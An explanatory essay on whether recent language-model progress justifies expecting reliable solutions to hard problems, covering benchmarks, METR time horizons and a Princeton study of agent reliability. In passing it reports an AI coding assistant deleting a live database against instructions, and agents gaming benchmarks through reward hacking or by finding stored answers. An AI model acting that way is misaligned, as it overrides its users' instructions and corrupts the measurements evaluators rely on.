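# Will Large Language Models Become Reliable at Hard Problems? What Recent Progress Does and Does Not Show

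## Language models and the argument from their recent progress

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it first to predict text, then to follow instructions and complete tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, leading systems now pass licensing exams in law and medicine and produce working software from simple prompts. They could do neither reliably when ChatGPT launched three years earlier.

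The speed of that change has led many people to expect that language models will soon solve hard problems reliably and safely. The progress is impressive, but it is less clear that it justifies this expectation.

### From predicting text to completing tasks

Training starts with a very large collection of text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the actual next token and changes the model's adjustable numbers, called weights, to make that token slightly more probable. Formally, training lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the actual next token. A perfect prediction (*p* = 1) scores 0, and the score rises as *p* falls. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers repeat this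 over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. To write, the finished model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

A model with this training alone continues text plausibly but does not reliably do what a user wants, so developers also show it examples of good answers and reward the kinds of answer that people prefer. For hard problems, reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score has mattered more. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made its r1 model. The company gave an earlier model a batch of hard problems, then trained it to do more of what had led to right answers and less of what had led to wrong ones.

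Reinforcement learning needs a way to grade a model's attempts. A program can quickly check whether code passes its tests, but no comparable check exists for the choice of a new research direction, which may take years to prove right or wrong. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives that choice as an example of work to which reinforcement learning is harder to apply.

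Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. This helps because a model performs a limited amount of calculation for each token, so writing more tokens before answering lets it do more work on the problem. Bengio and colleagues give a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning steps answered "a sugar cube" and explained at some length why this fitted. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before answering that it was a coffee bean.

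An agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps through tools such as a browser, a code runner or a database. The model only produces text. Surrounding software carries out the commands in that text and adds the results to the model's input before the next step. An agent repairing a program might open a file, change a line, run the tests, find two of them failing and change the line again. Because each step builds on the ones before, a small problem can disrupt later steps. Bengio and colleagues note that a pop-up advertisement on a website can derail an entire task.

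### Benchmarks and hard problems

Developers and outside evaluators compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. If the test questions have leaked into the training text, a high score may reflect memory more than skill. Bengio and colleagues report that most developers neither track nor disclose such leaks. They also describe an "evaluation gap," in which systems often do better in controlled tests than in real use.

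A benchmark also needs some measure of how difficult its tasks are. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the time a skilled person takes to finish a task. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates for software tasks as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66.

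Here, a problem is hard if it takes a skilled person hours or longer, or if nobody has yet solved it. The second condition is needed because an open problem in mathematics has no human completion time. Working time is a rough proxy for difficulty. Copying out a ledger can take a day and require no insight, while a proof may take an hour to write down once somebody has had the idea.

### Carlini's essay

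The account of r1 comes from a longer argument that people can know little about where these models are heading. Carlini published it in March 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic, and began with his own past views. In talks from roughly 2018 to 2021, he had treated language models as toys that were interesting to study and perhaps useful for translation, but had no general practical value. He kept this view after GPT-2, GPT-3 and PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights that could explain jokes. By 2025 he relied on language models in his work, and he wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind.

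Although Carlini was a convert, he recommended very wide error bars. He wrote that it would not surprise him if language models did most or even all economically useful cognitive work better than human experts within three to five years, or if in five years they had merely become cheaper and somewhat better. He expected something in between. A month earlier, in his *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025), he had looked at readers' predictions about AI in 2027 and 2030. He had asked them for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the truth, and in the subtitle he called them "(probably) over-confident".

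His argument for rapid growth depends on technologies that help to improve themselves. Engineers use precise machines to build more precise ones, and the fastest way to develop a new generation of computer chips is to use the previous one. Language models may be another such technology. DeepSeek had improved a model by training it on its own successful answers, and programmers were already using models to write some of the code for later ones.

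Carlini's example of a plateau is the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget was 0.1% in 1958, grew tenfold in three years and then fourfold in the next four. In the mid-1960s, with astronauts in orbit and a Moon landing in prospect, a sensible observer could have predicted lunar bases and people on Mars. Within about five years the share had halved, and it never recovered; nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. Carlini thinks that spending on that scale achieved by brute force what the technology of the day could not sustain. He sees a similarity in language models, whose largest training runs he estimates cost tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 and tens of millions five years later. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of current frontier runs at about $500 million for computing power alone.

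Carlini once thought that some built-in limit made a plateau the more likely outcome. A common argument compares improving language models to building taller towers or hot-air balloons to reach the Moon, where each gets closer but none will arrive. Physics explains why balloons fail, but he knows of no comparable law for language models, only a series of limits that sceptics proposed and models then passed. He still suspects that something fundamental will get in the way, but admits to having "no earthly idea what that limitation will be". He is also unsure who has the burden of proof. Anyone who promises a machine that outdoes people at everything ought to show that it can exist. Yet once a trend has held while its inputs grew a millionfold, perhaps sceptics have to explain why it should stop before the next thousandfold increase.

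Eight months later, Carlini (2025) was at Anthropic and still undecided. In *Are large language models worth it?*, he cites GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The best score had risen from 55% to 92% in about a year, a nearly sixfold drop in errors, and he calls the gain hard to overstate. He also doubts that GPQA measures what people cite it as measuring. It covers only three sciences, in English, and its questions were written for humans, so they may not test models well.

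According to the March essay, models beginning to help train their successors would be a sign of rapid growth, while funding running out within a year or two would be a sign of a plateau. By November 2026 the evidence on both leaned towards growth. METR had examined internal data at Anthropic and estimated, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its earlier pace, mostly through its own use of AI. The estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Funding had not run out either. Newsroom America mentions a "blockbuster" stock-market debut for Anthropic.

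### The trend argument

Many people draw a more confident conclusion from the same record. The commentator Richard Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* quotes one of his critics, who lists several measures that have grown exponentially and concludes, "Extrapolation of such trends suggests very short timelines." People who make this argument usually cite METR's chart of task lengths. According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, the chart is commonly taken to mean that models may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Investors study the chart too, and the Indian Express article *How do you measure an AI boom?* says it is only a slight exaggeration that the chart is holding up the world's stock markets.

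An extrapolated line is not yet an argument about dependable solutions to hard problems. To get from one to the other, the trend argument needs four premises:

1. Measured performance on hard tasks has risen fast and steadily.
2. The measurements represent the hard problems that people want solved.
3. Rising average success brings rare and tolerable failure with it.
4. The rise will continue for long enough.

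Therefore, language models will reliably and safely solve hard problems.

Reliability depends on how often a system succeeds, how consistent and predictable it is, and how much harm its failures do.

Premise 1 gets most of the attention and has the most support. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's own update of November 2026, reports the rise and adds that capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Some support also comes from people who probably have no financial reason to praise the tools. LWN, a news site for Linux and free-software developers, says models are improving less quickly than AI companies would like their funders to believe, but it also notes that many open-source maintainers describe a real change in the quality of security reports.

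Without premise 2, higher scores would be evidence only of improvement on the tests. Witkin objects that METR's original tasks are unrealistic because a program must be able to score all of them and few penalize mistakes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark trends with figures on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google, and finds that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than the trends imply. Results on METR's newer, more open-ended tasks somewhat support this worry. Newsroom America reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

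Premise 3 is easy to miss when the chart is described in terms of "success". The main version of METR's chart shows the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, and a tool that fails half the time can't be trusted to run a payroll unsupervised. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% threshold does not address reliable performance at all. He would like to see the curves for 95% and 99%.

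Premise 4 concerns the future, for which there is the least evidence. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, and they find little agreement among experts on which is most likely. Infobae reports that METR saw nothing that would greatly slow progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months, but expressed no confidence in that finding.

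If one of these premises turns out to be doubtful, the argument no longer guarantees its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. Speech recognition is a good example. Pieraccini (2026), in *The AI Illusion*, recalls that in the 1990s he and many colleagues thought natural spoken dialogue with machines was a few years away, and that they kept saying so every year for decades. Machines did eventually meet the expectations, nearly thirty years later and with a completely different technology.

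Small doubts about each premise can add up to a larger doubt about the whole argument. Suppose someone gives each of the four premises a 90% chance of being true. If the premises are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If they are not independent, the chance can be anywhere from 60% (when no two premises are ever false together) to 90% (when they are only false together). The conclusion is at least as likely to be true as all four premises together, because it could also be true for reasons the argument leaves out. A person can therefore consistently reject the trend argument and still think its conclusion more likely than not.

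Nor does doubt about premise 4 amount to a forecast of collapse. Three outcomes are easy to run together:

- **Continued improvement:** the best models keep getting better at hard tasks, whether at the recent pace or at another.
- **Stagnation:** what the best models can do stops growing, or grows far more slowly, for a lasting period, whatever happens to funding.
- **An AI winter:** funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply for a period of years, as they did in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s.

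Progress in language models could stall without causing an AI winter. In the plateau that Carlini imagines, companies keep building the models into more products, and the models keep getting cheaper. A winter could also come while the models were still improving, if investors lost patience before they saw returns. Carlini thinks it might then be a long time before anyone learned how far the technology could have gone.

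## What it means to solve a problem reliably

The third premise of the trend argument is that failures become rare and tolerable as the success rate rises. A success rate is the share of attempts at a set of tasks that succeed. A user cannot tell from that number alone which attempts will fail, or whether a failure will waste a minute or a month of work.

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure, for a specified period and under specified conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that this definition does not yet transfer to AI agents. Nobody has settled whether an agent that reaches the right result by a forbidden route has failed, or can list in advance all the requests, websites and tools an agent will meet. The researchers looked instead at what industries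 such as aviation, nuclear power and car-making require of their systems, and found four recurring properties: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

### Four properties that a success rate leaves out

Consistency is whether a system does the same thing when it gets the same task again. An airline's AI agent is inconsistent if it grants a refund in only three out of five attempts with the same customer and policy. People do not always want consistency, since a brainstorming tool would be less useful if it returned the same ideas every time.

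A system is robust if it still performs well when conditions change in ways that should not matter. An AI travel agent is not robust if it books the right flight when asked for "Friday morning" but the wrong one when asked for "Friday AM".

Predictability is whether a user can tell when the system is likely to be wrong. It has two parts, which are easy to confuse:

- Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.
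- Discrimination is whether confidence is higher on the tasks that succeed than on the tasks that fail. Suppose a code-review agent attaches 70% confidence to every bug it reports, and 70% of the bugs are real. Its calibration is perfect, but the numbers are no help in deciding which reports to check.

Rabanser and colleagues define safety narrowly, as how often a system breaks its rules and how severe the consequences are. If two file-management agents each fail a fifth of their tasks, but one puts documents in the wrong folder and the other permanently deletes them, the second is less safe.

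### Two agents that both succeed 90% of the time

Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of their attempts at the same large set of tasks. One, the steady agent, always fails the same tenth of the tasks and always completes the rest. The other, the erratic agent, has a 10% chance of failing any attempt at any task. A benchmark that runs each task once would give them the same score.

Repeated runs distinguish a steady agent from an erratic one with the same average success rate. pass^k is the share of tasks a system solves in all of *k* attempts, while pass@k is the share it solves at least once in *k* attempts. The steady agent always solves the same 90% of tasks, so both measures are 90% for any *k*. The erratic agent has an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt at any task, so its pass^5 is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and its pass@5 is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%.

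For most purposes the steady agent is easier to use. Its user has to identify the tenth of tasks it fails only once, and can then give those tasks to a person or look for a common cause and fix it. The erratic agent has no fixed set of tasks that it fails. If it prepares the same report every week for five weeks, there is a 41% chance that at least one report is wrong, and four correct reports don't make the fifth any more likely to be correct.

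Retrying usually fixes the erratic agent's failures but never the steady agent's. If a program can check each result and a failed attempt does no harm, the erratic agent can repeat a task until a result passes, which would take 1.1 attempts on average. Software with a thorough set of tests comes close to meeting these conditions, but a refund does not, because the money has gone before anyone checks. So pass@k measures what a system can do with a good checker, and pass^k measures what it can do without one.

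Most real agents fall between these two extremes. The pass^k metric comes from tau-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark. As *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) summarises the tau-bench result, agents that succeed in 60% of single attempts may manage only 25% when several attempts must all succeed.

### How rare failure has to be

The success rate a system needs to be reliable enough for a particular use depends on how much a failure costs and how much it costs to catch one. Suppose an agent gets 2% of invoices wrong and each uncaught mistake costs $100. The expected loss is $2 an invoice, so a check that catches the mistakes is worth having if it costs less than that. If a mistake costs $100,000, the expected loss is $2,000 an invoice, and the company should pay a person to check every one, which removes much of the reason for using the agent. The agent's failure rate would have to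 fall to 1 in 50,000 to bring the expected loss on unchecked invoices back to $2.

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, where a person reviews the output before it takes effect, from automation, where the output is the final action. Coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because programmers could read the code before using it. In their view, people can get good use out of an assistant that completes nine tasks in ten, but if nobody can predict which tasks it will fail, the same agent is "an unacceptable autonomous system".

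Older industries have much stricter targets. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety equipment, grades systems by Safety Integrity Level (SIL). According to Rabanser and colleagues, the strictest level, SIL 4, requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. These targets aren't directly comparable with benchmark scores, because both cover only dangerous failures and the aviation target is measured per flight hour rather than per task.

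In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier draft of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that agents working unsupervised when the stakes are high would need an accuracy somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% before reliability stopped being a problem. This range is their judgement rather than a calculated figure. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it.

### How many tests it takes to show that failure is rare

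If a system fails on average once in 1,000 runs, the chance that it completes *n* independent runs without a failure is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is 2,995. A higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely, so a tester who sees no failures in about 3,000 runs can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4,700 runs in total to reach the same confidence.

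To rule out a given failure rate, a tester needs a run of successes roughly as long as three divided by that rate. Showing 99.999% accuracy takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. Confirming the aviation target this way would take three billion flight hours, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. Aviation therefore cannot rely on counting failures in test flights. Its standards also demand deterministic software, explicit operating conditions and an analysis of how each part might fail. Agents do not yet have an agreed equivalent of these standards.

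The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones. If the tester ran the steady agent on one task 3,000 times, it would succeed every time or fail every time, and the tester would learn only about that task. The tester needs about 3,000 different tasks, sampled to match the requests that arrive in real use. Even then, the results may no longer apply once the system changes. Rabanser and colleagues point out that developers update their models often, that any update can change a system's reliability, and that even a small edit to its instructions can alter its behaviour.

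### How the Princeton study measured reliability

Rabanser and colleagues presented the final version of their study at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks.

GAIA contains 165 questions that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. People typically answer more than 90% of them correctly. In tau-bench, an agent talks to a simulated airline customer, follows the airline's policy and changes bookings in a database. A program compares the final database with the correct one. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so the Princeton group used only the other 26.

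Every model attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, to zero. Any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in the chips' arithmetic and the load on the servers. The researchers also used GPT-4o to reword each task in five ways, to resemble what a hurried person might type, such as "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". In other runs, they renamed data fields and changed date formats, or injected faults such as timeouts into a fifth of the tool calls. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They also used GPT-4o to check the transcripts for broken rules, such as refunds of the wrong amount.

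The scores run from 0 to 1, and these are the main ones:

- Outcome consistency on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of the five runs that succeeded. It is 1 if all runs end the same way and would be 0 for an even split.
- Robustness is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, with a ceiling of 1.
- Calibration is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success, after sorting the tasks into groups by confidence.
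- Discrimination is the chance that a random success received higher confidence than a random failure. Guessing would score 0.5.
- Overall predictability is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 0 or 1. An agent that answered "50%" every time would score 0.75.

Consistency also includes whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

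### Large gains in accuracy and smaller ones in reliability

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months in which capability rose rapidly. In the study's online dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy averaged over the two benchmarks ranges from 17% for the weakest model to 80% for the strongest, while average overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

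The table compares the oldest model in the study, Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024), with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025, without extended reasoning) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The GAIA scores come from Princeton University's *Benchmark* page. The tau-bench scores come from the dashboard's *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *Agent* (for GPT-5.5) pages.

| | Haiku, GAIA | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA | Haiku, tau-bench | GPT-5.2, tau-bench | GPT-5.5, tau-bench |
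|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Safety (separate) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Whether these gains are small depends on the benchmark. On GAIA, the share of failed attempts fell from 87% for Haiku to 37% for GPT-5.5, but the distance from a perfect reliability score shrank only from 0.31 to 0.21. On tau-bench, failures fell from 80% to 21%, and the distance shrank from 0.30 to 0.11, a cut of nearly two-thirds that is hard to call small. Rabanser and colleagues describe the tau-bench gains as moderate, and suggest that the benchmark's narrow choice of actions may make consistent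 behaviour easier than it is on the open web.

Calibration improved most clearly, from an average of 0.36 over both benchmarks for Haiku to 0.89 for GPT-5.5. Compliance with rules also improved: Haiku broke no rules in only 36% of its tau-bench tasks, compared with 95% for GPT-5.2. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

Discrimination on GAIA did not improve in the same way. Haiku scored 0.73, GPT-5.2 scored 0.80 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.76. The most accurate model on GAIA, at 79%, scored only 0.57, which is close to guessing. A recent model's stated confidence is therefore a fair guide to how often it is right overall, but a much poorer guide to which of its answers are wrong, and people need to know that to decide which answers to check.

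Consistency did not improve reliably either. GPT-5.5 has an outcome consistency of 0.60 on GAIA. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all runs agree, 0.36 if one differs from the rest, and 0.04 if two do. An average of 0.60 therefore means that the model passed some runs and failed others on at least four tasks in ten.

This score can stay flat, though, even when an agent becomes much better at succeeding repeatedly, because the formula treats a 10% chance of success exactly like a 90% chance. Haiku's outcome consistency on GAIA is 0.84, well above GPT-5.5's, because it failed most tasks every time. The most accurate model also scores 0.84, because it usually succeeds. If the erratic agent had improved from 10% to 90%, its long-run consistency score would have stayed at 0.64, while its pass^5 would have risen from 1 in 100,000 to 59%. For someone who needs a job done properly every time, pass^k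 is therefore the better measure.

Most models were robust to technical faults but less robust to changes in wording. When questions were reworded, GPT-5.2's accuracy on GAIA fell to 73% of its normal level and GPT-5.5's fell to 91%. Gupta found a similar weakness in a much smaller test of two older models on 20 tasks. Rewording and distracting details lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%, an increase from 5 failures to 19 in 160 runs under each condition.

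The good results on faults may be partly due to an easy test. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the testing software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. If 20% of calls are faulty at first, the agent would have to deal with a fault in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

### The study's limits

Two benchmarks cover a small part of what people ask agents to do, and 26 tasks are very few for judging rare failures. Even if an agent solved all 26 tasks, and the tasks were independent, that would rule out only failure rates above about 11%, at 95% confidence. Repeating each task five times shows how much an agent's results vary on the same task, but it does not add new tasks.

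The study also used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, for each benchmark. Another scaffold might give different results. Gupta ran the same models in two designs and found that a simple one recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while one that also made the model reflect on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which may be unreliable. Setting the temperature to zero removes variation that some agents need for their best accuracy, so the study may overstate how reliable such agents can be.

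The final version corrects two problems in the preprint. The earlier consistency formula gave a task zero if even one of its five runs differed from the others, so the group fixed it. On GAIA, some agents could reach the correct answers, either in a file stored beside the question or in copies of the benchmark online. The group removed the answers from the file and blocked common websites that host the copies. Consistency figures quoted from the preprint, such as the range of 30% to 75% in the group's post, are therefore out of date. The newest model in the final version came out in May 2026.

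### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

A system that never fails is also consistent, and it can justifiably report full confidence every time. Perhaps, then, developers should just keep raising accuracy rather than work on reliability separately.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that this is true of a perfect system but consider it nearly irrelevant in practice. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Until accuracy is close to 100%, two equally accurate models can fail in quite different ways, as the steady and erratic agents do.

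The point about harder benchmarks is weaker than it looks because, even if new tests keep scores low on new tasks, people can go on delegating old ones, where accuracy may come close to 100%. At 99.9% accuracy, pass^5 is 99.9% for a steady agent and 99.5% for an erratic one, a difference few users would notice. Over 1,000 repetitions, however, the steady agent still completes 99.9% of its tasks every time, while the erratic agent does so for only 37%, which a company running the same job all day would notice. High accuracy also doesn't show how bad the remaining failures are, and one might be like the time Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database against instructions.

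Reliability may also be improving quickly enough even though accuracy is improving faster. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that agents would reach 100% reliability in three years if the trend in their earlier draft continued in a straight line. They don't think it will, because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. Between Haiku and GPT-5.5, the average score's distance from perfect fell from 0.31 to 0.16 in about two years. If it kept halving at that pace, it would reach 0.01 after another eight years and 0.001 after about fifteen. This is only a rough illustration, because two models are far too few to establish a rate, and the group presents its own view of the curve as an expectation that has yet to be tested.

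## How fast measured performance has risen

The trend argument relies on the claim that measured performance on hard tasks has risen fast and steadily. The usual evidence is METR's time horizon, because it puts models released years apart on a single scale of human working time. Ordinary benchmarks stop being informative once models answer nearly every question, and scores on different benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

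METR chose task length as its measure of AI ability partly because of how agents fail. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it observes that agents often seem to struggle more to string together long sequences of actions than to carry out any single step. It also found that the time a human expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will complete it.

### How METR computes a time horizon

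METR first works out how long each task takes a person. According to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable times, so it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

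The model then attempts the same tasks. METR connects it to tools, fixes obvious problems on a small practice set, and runs it six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. Software scores each run as a success or a failure. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking (exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the intended task) and change the scores where necessary.

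Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. It can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Suppose a model has *h* = 2 hours and *b* = 1. Its chance of success is two in three on a one-hour task, one in three on a four-hour task and one in five on an eight-hour task. It reaches 80% only on tasks of half an hour or less.

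A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a single 1,000-hour task.

A 50% success rate can also come from either the steady or the erratic agent of the previous section. GPT-5 was a mixture of the two. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, it succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

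### From four minutes to a working week

Lee gives METR's estimates for several models. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 4 minutes. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon rose 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, doubling about every 4.7 months.

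METR then began to run out of tasks that the best models could not do. It had enlarged its task collection in January, but in its February progress report it called even the larger one "nearly saturated" (METR, 2026). In May it added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Kinniment and colleagues' update of 20 November 2026 addresses this shortage. Newsroom America reports that it adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, on which models did worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures fit the earlier ones reasonably well, since a rise from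 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September, when OpenAI released Astra, implies a doubling time of about four months.

A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold a year (3.33 doublings, and 2^3.33 ≈ 10). If that continued, a 40-hour horizon would become 400 hours in one year and 4,000 in two. The result depends heavily on the doubling time, and METR has published several estimates. Its original estimate, in March 2025, was about seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) estimated 196 days for the full series since 2019, but 89 days for models since 2024.

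| Doubling time | Source | Growth in a year | 40 hours after one year | 40 hours after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | 17-fold | 690 hours | 11,800 hours |
| 3.6 months | Faisal, November 2026 | 10-fold | 400 hours | 4,000 hours |
| 196 days | METR, models since 2019 | 3.6-fold | 145 hours | 530 hours |
| 7 months | METR, March 2025 | 3.3-fold | 130 hours | 430 hours |

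A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. After two years, the slowest of these rates would lead to tasks that take about eleven working weeks, and the fastest to tasks that take nearly six working years. All four rates describe past progress, and the table only shows what would follow if one of them continued.

Optimists can point out that the rise has been roughly exponential for years. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. METR also considered a curve that levels off, but it could not estimate a ceiling because it had seen no sign of growth slowing. In follow-up work it found similar exponential trends outside software, although the time horizons differed between fields.

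The measured horizons may even have been too low. In early 2026 agents wrote a web browser and a C compiler, well-specified projects that typically take people weeks or months. The results had flaws, but they were better than one would expect from agents with a horizon of a few hours.

### Whether other measures agree

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, which helps check whether the rapid rise on METR's chart is peculiar to METR's tasks. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the index, estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On OpenAI's internal version of the index, progress since August 2025 has been 16.4 points a year.

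The index is good evidence that the rise has been steady, but it is hard to say whether 14 points a year is fast, because a point does not correspond to any amount of work. When Mythos's result on METR's chart alarmed people, Marcus noted that Mythos was not far off trend on the index, which is a broader measure. That is a fair reply to anyone who thought progress had suddenly jumped, but it is not an objection to premise 1, which depends only on the trend.

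There is less agreement about whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. It also warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

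METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic nearly doubled also points to an acceleration. Infobae reports that the speed-up since October 2025, measured on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times. After considering other evidence, METR thought the true figure might be between 1.3 and 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look fast by comparison. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

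Scores on individual benchmarks also rose. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that during 2025 the best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take mathematicians hours or days, rose from about 10% to about 25%. Over the same period, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts in more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%.

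The results above all come from tests, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks from the company's own research without help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

These figures allow a rough comparison with METR's. If we treat the two groups of tasks as typically 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoints) and draw a logistic curve through the two success rates for each month, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, a doubling time of five months. A curve through two points gives a crude estimate, and iXBT reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. Still, the growth is not much slower than on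 METR's chart, though the horizon is far shorter than a working week.

Naam reads OpenAI's figures less favourably. He finds that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. The two readings use different success rates and different months, so both could be right. If they are, the length of task that agents at OpenAI sometimes complete has been growing faster than the length they complete 80% of the time.

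### Why the newest estimates are the least certain

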